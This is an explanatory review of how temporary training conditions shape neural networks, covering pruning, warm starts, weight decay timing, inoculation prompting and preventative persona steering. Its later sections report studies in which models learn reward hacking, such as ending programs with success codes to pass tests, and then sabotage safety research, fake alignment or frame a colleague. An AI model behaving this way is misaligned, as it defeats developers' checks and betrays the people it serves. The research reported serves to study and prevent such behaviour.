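Repeating a full training run ten times is impractical for a large language model, so researchers usually delete weights during a single run. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, tested over 80 schedules for doing this. Starting to prune after 25% of the training computation and finishing at 75% gave close to the lowest loss. They also found that a standard formula for predicting a model's loss still works if it uses the average number of weights during training:

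loss = A / (average number of weights)^α + B / (number of training tokens)^β + E

A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the data. For example, if a model has 100 million weights for the first half of its training steps and 20 million for the second, its average is 60 million, so the formula predicts about the same loss as for a dense model with 60 million weights throughout. Jin and colleagues trained four pairs of sparse and dense models with matching average weight counts, and the two models in each pair finished with similar losses. They found the same with models of more than a billion weights.

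The deleted weights contributed to the final result, since the formula predicts a higher loss for a dense model of the final size trained on the same text. But the formula also allows more text to make up for fewer weights, at least partly. The experiments therefore show that temporary weights help when the amount of text is fixed, but they don't show that a sparse model needs them to learn as well. Jin and colleagues did not compare their models with ones that stayed sparse throughout training, and *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) describes dynamic sparse training as still underexplored for large language models. Nittala and colleagues' method improved perplexity in GPT-2, but it also started with a dense warm-up.

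After pretraining, the choice of weights seems to matter much less. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a large enough random subset of a pretrained model's weights is enough for reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers. This counts against there being a single special ticket in such models. It provides little evidence about the extra weights' role in pretraining, because pretraining used the whole network.

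### Which part training needed

The extra weights don't all have to be present at once. Liu and colleagues' sparse ResNet-50 matched the accuracy of the dense one with 80% of its weights missing throughout training. With 90% missing, it fell 1.3 points short even after twice the training, but the lack of dense training doesn't seem to explain the gap. In the normal training time, gradually pruning a dense network gave almost the same accuracy as dynamic sparse training (73.9% and 73.8%). Repeated rounds of pruning can do better, and Paul and colleagues report removing about nine-tenths of ResNet-50's weights this way without losing accuracy. But this takes many training runs, so the advantage may come from the extra training rather than from the dense network.

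If a large, very sparse network has its connections fixed in advance, it needs both a good mask and some early training. Neither a good mask on the starting weights nor a random mask on an early checkpoint was enough. The full dense run probably contributes mainly the information in the mask. A network that can change its connections during training seems able to acquire much of this information without a dense run, so the dense network is useful but replaceable, at least at moderate sparsity.

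## Warm starts and early training conditions

The pruned networks in the rewinding experiments needed a period of early training. Like a curriculum, that period is a past condition of training, so the finished network contains no part corresponding to it that could be ablated. The same is true of the data a network saw first, or a penalty that applied only during its first epochs.

### Starting from an earlier network

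When new data arrive, a warm start continues training from the previous network's weights instead of from new random ones. This can save time, but Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that it often gives a worse network. They trained image classifiers on a random half of the training images until learning levelled off, then on all of them, and compared these with fresh networks trained on all the images from the start. Both kinds fit the training images equally well, but the warm-started networks were less accurate on new images.

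| Images and network | Training method | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | Plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Adam is a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, showed little harm, as expected, because its loss has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. The accuracies were probably low because training used a small fixed learning rate and no altered copies of the images.

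Both halves of the data came from the same collection, so the first half was not misleading or out of date. A few epochs of training on it were enough to cause the damage. Ash and Adams also tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks then matched fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights. They seem to have generalised well by largely forgetting the first phase. That phase was not a scaffold, because leaving it out gave an equally good or better network.

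### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams found a way to keep the time saving without losing accuracy. Before each new round of training, they shrink every weight toward zero and add a little random noise:

new starting weight = λ × old weight + noise

Setting λ to 1 without noise gives an ordinary warm start, and setting it to 0 gives a fresh start. In one experiment, a ResNet received CIFAR-10 images in batches of 1,000 and, after each batch, trained on all the images received so far. With λ = 0.6, it trained much faster than networks retrained from scratch and matched their accuracy.

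They suggest that the method works because it balances the gradients from old and new images. A warm-started network already classifies the old images confidently, so they produce small gradients, while the new images produce large ones. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about the old images without changing most of its answers. In a simple network with L layers and no bias terms or normalisation, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output scores by λᴸ. Suppose a three-layer network choosing between two classes scores the correct class for an old image 10 points above the other, which gives it a probability of 99.995%. With λ = 0.6, the gap falls to 2.16 and the probability to about 90%. The network still gives the same answer, but the image now has a large enough loss to contribute to learning again.

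Other ways of reducing confidence, such as shrinking only the last layer or penalising confident answers, did not close the gap, and neither did ordinary weight decay. Balanced gradients may therefore be only part of the explanation.

Pretraining is also a warm start, and it usually helps. Whether a warm start helps seems to depend on how much data the second task provides. When Ash and Adams trained a network on one image collection and then on part of another, the warm start often helped if that part was small. Beyond a certain size, a fresh network frequently did better. They could not predict that size, and for dissimilar collections a fresh network was sometimes better at every size. Shrinking and perturbing the weights did at least as well as the better of the two.

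### Blurred images at the start

Early data can do more damage when they lack something the network will need later. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, modelled their experiment on cataracts in infancy, which can permanently impair sight if surgeons remove them too late. They reduced CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged them again, which removed the fine detail. They then trained a network on these blurred images for a varying number of epochs, followed by 160 epochs on sharp ones.

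If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate, with up to three times the usual error. To find the most sensitive period, Achille and colleagues also blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different times. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, and blurring late in training did little or no harm.

The damage also depended on the kind of disturbance. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels caused no lasting damage, and replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. A plausible reason is that the network learns to rely on coarse shapes when it trains on blurred images, whereas it learns nothing about images from noise.

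Achille and colleagues explain the timing with Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights:

Fisher information = average of |slope of log p(y | x) with respect to the weights|²

Here x is a training image and y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. In ordinary training, this quantity rose quickly and then fell as accuracy levelled off. It closely tracked the network's sensitivity to blur. The researchers propose that a network forms its important connections during the rise and afterward loses the ability to reorganise them. The matching curves support this idea but don't establish it, since other things change during the same epochs.

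The learning rate schedule can contribute to the lasting effects of early training conditions. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced both the blur effect and the warm-start effect in a ResNet-18. The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs of blurred images, the network began training on sharp ones at less than 5% of the original rate. When Pawlak reset the rate to its starting value at that point, the warm-start gap disappeared and the blur gap shrank greatly.

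The finding that early conditions can do damage therefore replicated, but much of the damage was not permanent. Achille and colleagues also saw a critical period with a constant learning rate, and took this as evidence that the falling learning rate was not the explanation. But their constant rate was 0.001, a hundredth of the rate Pawlak reset to, so the network may have learned too slowly throughout to recover. Recovery after resetting the learning rate also fits the earlier warm-start results, in which networks recovered by moving far from their starting weights.

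Simple models suggest that more than one process is involved. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods in purely linear networks and links them to competition between sources of information. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) points out that those experiments impaired one half of the network and the other half took over. That differs from a whole network becoming harder to train.

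### Losing the ability to learn

Researchers call that second problem loss of plasticity. A network that has lost plasticity learns less from new data in a fixed amount of training, whether or not it has forgotten what it learned before.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in rotation. After each rotation, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, recorded how quickly the copy's loss fell, and discarded the copy. More training on the eight languages at first made Vietnamese easier for the larger models to learn, but eventually made it harder for every model. The learning rate did not decay, and the researchers reset the optimiser for each language, so the falling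 learning rate that Pawlak identified can't explain the slower learning.

Larger models held out longer. A fitted formula gives the onset, counted in blocks of 5 billion training tokens:

onset ≈ 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a one-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. The prediction extrapolates from much smaller models, but it roughly agrees with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which found that longer pretraining can make a model harder to adapt. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, that effect appeared in one-billion-parameter models after more than 2 trillion tokens.

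Models can also lose plasticity without abrupt changes in their data. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss is smaller when data change gradually, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw it in three small models trained on a fixed mixture of all eight languages. Pretraining can thus help a model learn a new task if it stops early enough, but hinder it if it continues too long.

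### Weight decay that can stop early

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights that also features in grokking, is the clearest case of a scaffold among these conditions. Engineers usually apply it throughout training. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and varied when weight decay started and stopped.

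A ResNet-18 trained with weight decay throughout had a test error of about 5%. Stopping the weight decay after 100 epochs left the error about the same, but starting it at epoch 50 and keeping it on raised the error to about 7%. Applying weight decay for only 50 epochs improved accuracy over no weight decay by 1.92 percentage points when it began at epoch 0, 1.39 at epoch 25 and 0.24 at epoch 50.

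Early weight decay therefore passes both tests for a scaffold. Leaving it out early does damage that later weight decay doesn't repair, and removing it halfway through training does no harm. Data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images, could also stop after about 100 epochs without measurable harm. Adding it only near the end brought little benefit, but there was no sharp cut-off as there was for weight decay.

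Late weight decay may have had little effect partly because it was weaker. Weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate, which fell by 3% per epoch here too, so a penalty applied from epoch 50 to 100 shrank the weights only about a fifth as much as one applied from epoch 0 to 50.

Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* by comparing periods in which the learning rate was constant. They trained language models with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a roughly fixed size. In models of 162 million, 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters, weight decay during the first 10% of training lowered the final loss, but the same amount of weight decay starting 60% of the way through training raised it. The next table shows the results of starting weight decay at the beginning of training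 and continuing it for different lengths of time.

| Share of training with weight decay | Change in final loss, 162 million parameters | Change in final loss, 405 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First 10% | −0.018 | −0.025 |
| First 20% | −0.030 | −0.035 |
| First 50% | −0.037 | −0.028 |
| First 75% | −0.014 | +0.011 |
| All of it | +0.028 | +0.088 |

At this strength, weight decay helped only if it stopped early enough. In five pairs of runs with the smaller model, weaker decay throughout training lowered the loss by 0.010, while strong decay in the first 10% of training lowered it by 0.017. Both gains are small. At 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters, average accuracy on five standard tasks was almost the same with early decay as with constant decay.

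The benefit can take a long time to appear. In one run of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, weight decay lasted for the first 44% of training. When it stopped, the loss was 0.26 higher than in a run without weight decay. The model with early weight decay caught up only after 73% of training and finished with a loss 0.028 lower. An evaluator who compared the two models when the weight decay ended would have rejected the better schedule.

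### Exceptions to the early rule

Similarly, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that weight decay which starts strong and then relaxes consistently beats constant decay in language models. But when Arefin and colleagues used AdamW, a more common optimiser, early decay helped the 162-million-parameter model and slightly harmed the 405-million-parameter one. They also changed the learning rate and other settings, so the optimiser may not explain the different result.

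*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) describes a task in which weight decay at the very start of training had no effect. A small transformer learned to apply two scrambling rules in a row and was tested on pairs of rules it had not seen together.

| When weight decay was on | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Never | 15% |
| First quarter of training | 15% |
| Second quarter | 93% |
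| Last quarter | 74% |
| Throughout, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

Ali argues that weight decay works once memorising has got ahead of the general rule, because it can then hold memorising back, whereas at the start it shrinks both equally. In support, Ali reports that starting the 5,000-step period of weight decay 400 steps later raised accuracy from 15% to 93%. However, the period also ended 400 steps later, so the steps added at the end may have made the difference, rather than those removed at the start. The effect was also absent on modular arithmetic, where constant weight decay worked better than a short burst. Early weight decay is evidently not a general requirement, and the useful period depends on the task.

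### Learning-rate warm-up

Nearly all large models go through another temporary condition, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start. In the usual version, the rate at step t is

learning rate = maximum rate × t / (number of warm-up steps)

Learning-rate warm-up typically lasts for 1% to 5% of pretraining, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) explain that the loss surface curves sharply while the loss is high, so a large step can overshoot. As the loss falls, the surface flattens and larger steps become safe. A schedule they derived from this matched carefully tuned warm-up. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, prove that warm-up speeds up gradient descent under certain assumptions about the loss.

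In both accounts, warm-up helps make training fast and stable, but it doesn't lead to a solution that training couldn't otherwise reach. It isn't always necessary, since Arefin and colleagues trained their main models without it. When they added it, the models with 162 million and 405 million parameters finished with a slightly higher loss, though the comparison is rough because the runs came from separate experiments. Warm-up also didn't replace early weight decay, which still gave better results than no decay.

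### What the weights record

The most obvious possible trace of early weight decay is smaller weights. In the 1.4-billion-parameter run, the weights were only 12% to 16% as large as those of an untreated twin when the decay stopped, and still only 60% to 66% as large at the end of training. Because Muon's updates have a fixed size, smaller weights change proportionally more at each step, so the early decay kept affecting training after it ended. To test whether weight size caused the benefit, Arefin and colleagues took pairs of smaller treated and untreated models at the point when the decay stopped, and rescaled the weights of one to match the size of the other's. At 162 million parameters, shrinking the untreated model's weights recovered 96% of the benefit, and enlarging the treated model's weights removed 97% of it.

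This trace is large, but an auditor could recognise it only by comparing the network with an otherwise identical one trained without the treatment, because small weights might also come from a different starting scale or from weak decay throughout training. In other networks, the trace is missing or reversed. Golatkar and colleagues found that weight decay during the first 50 epochs left *larger* final weights than weight decay from epoch 25 to 75, yet gave better accuracy. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that brief changes in weight decay can shift when a network generalises, during a period when the overall size of the weights barely changes in ordinary training.

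Fisher information has a similar problem. In Golatkar and colleagues' networks, its peak during training had a correlation of 0.92 with final accuracy, while its value at the end of training had a correlation of only 0.29, which was not statistically significant. The peak cannot be measured on the finished network. The direction of the relationship is also uncertain, because a higher peak went with better accuracy in these experiments, while blurred images raised Fisher information and lowered accuracy.

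Early training on blurred images leaves a more specific trace. Achille and colleagues found that a network trained only on sharp images had most of its Fisher information in the middle layers. In a network trained on blurred images for 100 epochs, the information was concentrated in the higher layers and stayed there when training continued on sharp images. An auditor with suitable images could measure this distribution in a finished network. But the researchers already knew which network had seen blurred images, and a different design or task might produce the same distribution.

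Detailed enough tests of a network's behaviour can also reveal something about its training history. When Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes early in training, overall accuracy could remain high, but the finished network often misclassified images from other classes as the affected ones. An auditor can see this pattern in a table of which classes the network confuses.

Measurements of weights and activations have not reliably detected loss of plasticity. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes a way to partly reset a network's weights, lists inactive neurons and growing weights among the suggested warning signs. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues checked both, along with how widely attention heads spread their attention, and found that none consistently tracked the loss. Training a copy of the model on new data did reveal it.

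Such a test can reveal differences that the loss doesn't show. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained one-billion-parameter models with different amounts of weight decay. The model with the standard amount had a lower loss than one with three times as much (2.609 against 2.621), but did noticeably worse after both had trained further on reasoning tasks. Stronger weight decay also left simpler attention matrices and made some information easier to read from the activations, which might explain the difference. An auditor with the final weights could run the same test on a copy. The result would show how readily the model learns now, but it wouldn't distinguish a long pretraining run from weak weight decay, since either could make a model learn poorly.

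## Prompts and steering used only during training

Early weight decay and learning-rate warm-up mostly affect how accurately or quickly a network learns. Other temporary training conditions affect a language model's disposition, including how it behaves in situations its training did not cover. Developers use these conditions mainly in fine-tuning, which trains a model further to adapt it to a task, because the task examples often contain habits the model should not learn.

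Such habits can spread to unrelated topics. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models that had learned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced inoculation prompting in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers take training examples that show an unwanted trait and add an instruction asking for that trait. They leave the answers unchanged, fine-tune as usual, and omit the instruction when they deploy the model.

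In their simplest example, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on school maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered unrelated questions in English if that instruction was absent, but still often used capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the finished model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

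The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. For each answer, the loss is

loss = −log P(answer, given the instruction and the question)

Suppose a model can only choose between Spanish and English, and chooses Spanish with probability 0.001. A Spanish training answer then has a loss of 6.9, and the slope that pushes up the model's score for Spanish is 1 minus that probability, or 0.999. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the loss and the slope both fall to about 0.05. Gradient descent then does little to make the model more likely to use Spanish, but it keeps training the model to use the capitals because they are still unlikely.

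Tan and colleagues tested this by first training a smaller model to speak Spanish whenever its instructions said "You are Bob". When they then used that sentence for inoculation, it worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. A similar link between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

Wichers and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing the intended task. They fine-tuned a model on programs that passed one visible test by returning the expected answer but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the finished model hacked less and solved more problems correctly than when they didn't. Instructions on unrelated subjects were much less effective, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

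They also found that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning usually worked better for inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. But in a fifth case, inoculation worked even though none of the instructions had made the original model hack, so reduced surprise can't be the whole explanation. A member of the project suggests in an online discussion of the paper that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen its "reward hacking persona".

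### What happens when the instruction returns

The main results in both papers come from prevention tests, which compare models trained with the instruction to models trained without it. Neither group receives the instruction during testing. A removal test instead compares one finished model's behaviour with and without the instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-4.1. Their training data contained 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 harmless examples. A model fine-tuned on this data often said its name was Hitler when a question asked for the same format. They used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" for inoculation.

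| Instruction during fine-tuning | Instruction during the test | Model gives its name as Hitler | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 31% | 11% |
| Present | Absent | At most 1% in seven of ten runs | 6% |
| Present | Present | Nearly 100% | 13% |

The instruction passes both tests for a scaffold, and removing it even improves the model's behaviour. It differs from the other scaffolds, such as the written reasoning steps that training can gradually withdraw, because restoring it brings out the trait it was meant to prevent.

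### Steering during fine-tuning

Preventative steering applies the same idea to a model's activations. It comes from work on persona vectors that researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme published in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is a difference between two averages:

v = average activation when the model shows the trait − average activation when it does not

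During fine-tuning, developers add a multiple of this vector to the activations:

new activation = ordinary activation + c × v

The vector already supplies the trait, so gradient descent is less likely to change the weights to produce it. Developers set c to zero after training. Alternatively, they can fine-tune normally and subtract the vector whenever the model runs.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared these methods while teaching a seven-billion-parameter model 1,000 facts about events that happened after its training data ended. Learning new facts can make a model more likely to hallucinate, or state things it has no basis for. Chen and Arditi scored hallucination from 0 to 100 and chose steering strengths that brought the score back to its original level.

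| Method | New facts answered correctly | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% | About 20 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | Higher |
| Vector added during fine-tuning, then removed | 79% | About 20 |
| Vector subtracted after fine-tuning | 37% | About 20 |

Adding the vector during training also preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while subtracting it afterward lowered accuracy substantially. Preventative steering did reduce accuracy on the new facts by 14 percentage points, but this was a much smaller drop than subtracting the vector afterward caused.

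Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found weaker suppression in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination or sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy still ranged from 28% to 76% and hallucination from 70% to 95%. Their training data showed the traits directly, and they steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Either difference could explain the weaker effect.

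General ability again held up, with MMLU accuracy varying by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths, but refusals of harmful requests changed a great deal. In the model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 61% to 22%, while steering against sycophancy raised the rate from 8% to 12%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small increase is uncertain. The large fall may mostly have undone damage from the fine-tuning data, which seems to have weakened refusals by itself.

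Both steering studies tested whether steering during training prevents a trait. Neither added the vector back to the finished model, so they don't show whether doing so would bring the trait back, as it does with prompts.

Steering can work where no instruction brings out the trait. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried three such cases, including a cipher that the model did not know and hate speech that it refused to write. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two cases. Their own method, which worked in all three, first trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce the unwanted trait. Developers then keep this adapter attached and frozen while a second one learns the task, and discard the first before deployment.

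### The same hacking under a different framing

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) applied inoculation to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), who reproduced the study's design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe how it worked. The Anthropic researchers first taught a model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through further training on synthetic documents. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training in which those methods worked. One method was to end a program with a success code before the tests could fail.

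Models that learned to cheat, or reward hack, also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models still cheated, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, even though the evaluations did not include the added instruction.

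This prevention test is unusually informative because the models learned to hack in both conditions. The Anthropic researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model to associate cheating with bad character, and that the new framing keeps training from activating this association. However, the framing may also change what the model learns to do. Jose and Stastny (2026) point out in *Shallow Beliefs* that permission to hack can make a model start hacking sooner, so the two versions of the training may differ in more than their framing.

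The timing of the framing also seems to matter. Dubiński and colleagues report that the Anthropic researchers rewrote finished transcripts to include permission to hack, then fine-tuned a model on them. Misalignment still spread, especially in tasks where the model acted as an agent. Ordinary safety training after the model had learned to hack removed misalignment from chat-like evaluations but left up to 70% of it in some agent evaluations.

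Anthropic has started using inoculation prompting in Claude's production training. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that fairly general wording worked in Anthropic's experiments, while Wichers and colleagues got their best fine-tuning results from specific instructions. Specific wording is harder to use because developers may not know in advance how a model will cheat.

### Replications with open models

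Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran each condition five times, using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Models trained without inoculation hacked almost every time and became more misaligned in simulated audits and two workplace scenarios. In one scenario, the model could frame a colleague to increase its own influence. Inoculated models, which had permission to hack during training, scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

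Their main experiment tested whether the framing would still work if the model learned it beforehand. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning taught it to hack, it was more misaligned than hacking models that had not seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Part of this gap came from misalignment that the documents caused by themselves. Even so, a model's stated view of hacking poorly predicted how learning to hack would affect it.

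Other replications gave less clear results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained open models of four sizes. The models usually learned to hack when their instructions described the methods, but they did not consistently become misaligned. When the researchers compared six framings on the smallest model, *inoculation* prompts produced the highest misalignment on two tests. Each framing had one run, and the training penalised the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, which may have limited misalignment in every condition.

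In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) found that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b learned many ways to cheat without any hints, yet showed essentially no broader misalignment on the evaluations from the Anthropic study. Inoculation therefore had almost nothing to prevent. Both models did become misaligned after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, so they were susceptible to misalignment from narrow training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the opposite of inoculation, using instructions that condemned cheating as evil while training still rewarded it. Hacking dipped briefly and then recovered, and misalignment stayed near zero.

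So the framing of reward hacking can matter a great deal, but only when hacking would otherwise spread into broader misbehaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the synthetic documents in earlier studies may have encouraged this spread by presenting reward hacking as a single trait with a bad reputation. But Jose and Stastny saw misalignment spread in models that received only hints, so the documents can't be the only cause.

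### A trait that stays tied to its prompt

The main objection to inoculation prompting is that it may teach a model *when* to show a trait instead of preventing it from learning the trait. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalisation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. A model that always sees the same sentence during fine-tuning may tie everything it learns to that sentence. Removing the sentence then suppresses both wanted and unwanted traits, whatever the sentence means.

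They tested this in seven settings, mostly with one run per condition. In some settings, sentences unrelated to the traits also suppressed a trait partly or fully. Inoculation prompts often weakened the wanted trait too. Using thousands of rephrased instructions instead of one fixed instruction usually restored the wanted trait, but in most settings it also brought back some of the unwanted one.

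Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalisation explains part of the effect, and that how much it explains varies with the setting. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions worked much less well. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that a prompt failed to prevent misalignment when it closely resembled their successful one but didn't mention the flawed code.

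Dubiński and colleagues looked for prompts other than the original instruction that bring the trait back, and in the Hitler experiment they found some. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but made others give their name as Hitler up to 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could revive the persona. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only very similar prompts revived it, which suggests that the choice of instruction affects how wide a range of prompts brings the trait back.

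They also inoculated models while teaching them to write insecure code. The models then gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and one trained on secure code did not, so the misalignment came from the fine-tuning on insecure code. Tan and colleagues had already found that mentioning secure or insecure code could bring back misalignment in such models.

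These experiments fine-tuned models on answers from other sources, while Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tested each difference separately, using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, restoring the exact training instruction produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's. Similar and opposite instructions no longer produced any misaligned answers. However, learning from its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B.

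Including reasoning in the training answers reduced misalignment in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the instruction restored, 3.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 6.3% when the researchers had removed the reasoning from the training answers. These results make it plausible that conditional misalignment is weaker in Anthropic's setting, but they don't establish it because the experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

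A prompt's resemblance to the training prompt seems to depend more on the model's internal representations than on wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive a suppressed trait more strongly when they produce activations closer to those of the training prompt, and that this similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than textual similarity did. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training instructions included a specially learned token, and every tested instruction containing it raised misalignment. Negating the instruction often didn't help. The same instructions had made no difference before the harmful fine-tuning.

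### Attempts to loosen the tie

Some newer methods train the model on evidence that the unwanted trait does not belong in ordinary contexts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of their training examples that showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They paired these with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of training, while the other examples kept the inoculation instruction. In all six settings, the models showed less of the unwanted trait under prompts that did not ask for it, and on average they kept more of the wanted one. Repeating the same examples with the inoculation instruction helped less, so the ordinary prompts contributed to the improvement.

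Users could still bring out the trait by asking for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this response by replacing bad answers with clean ones in some of the training examples that included the inoculation instruction. The trait declined roughly in line with the share of bad answers, but it was still substantial when half of them had been replaced.

Inoculation adapters do not use a training prompt. Riché and colleagues found that the basic version left fewer and much weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. A more elaborate version preserved more of the wanted trait but left more triggers.

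*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) keeps the prompt but replaces the English description of the trait with a learned token that users cannot type. After training with the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, typing the English description produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time. After training with the learned token, the rate was at most 8%, and in one case it fell from 32% to 0.1%. However, one of the three model families also lost some of the wanted behaviour. A competing method that tries to delete the trait leaked less of it, but kept less of the wanted behaviour in the other two families. Hiding the trait behind a token protects ordinary users but leaves testers without an obvious phrase to try.

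## Why removing a part at the end may show nothing

Testers who don't know which phrase brings back an inoculated trait can miss the trait. Ablation has a similar weakness, because removing a part of a finished network may change nothing for any of several reasons.

The structure may be gone by the end of training. Three of Pythia's early induction heads had turned into attention sinks by then, and removing them at that point did no harm. Or the structure may be vestigial, like the direct connection from first-layer heads to the output in Singh and colleagues' network, which was still there but hardly affected accuracy. In both cases, the finished network doesn't use the structure for its old job. But the structure may also still be working, with other parts compensating when it is removed. It would then be wrong to conclude from the ablation that the network doesn't use it.

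Earlier checkpoints can show that a structure has faded or lost its function. To detect compensation, researchers usually have to remove several parts together.

### Two parts that cover for each other

Suppose parts A and B can each supply the right answer, and the network's output is the larger of their two signals.

| Parts removed | Signal from A | Signal from B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
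| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either part alone costs nothing, and removing both costs everything. The difference is the interaction between them:

interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

Here it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For parts that do unrelated jobs, it would be 0.

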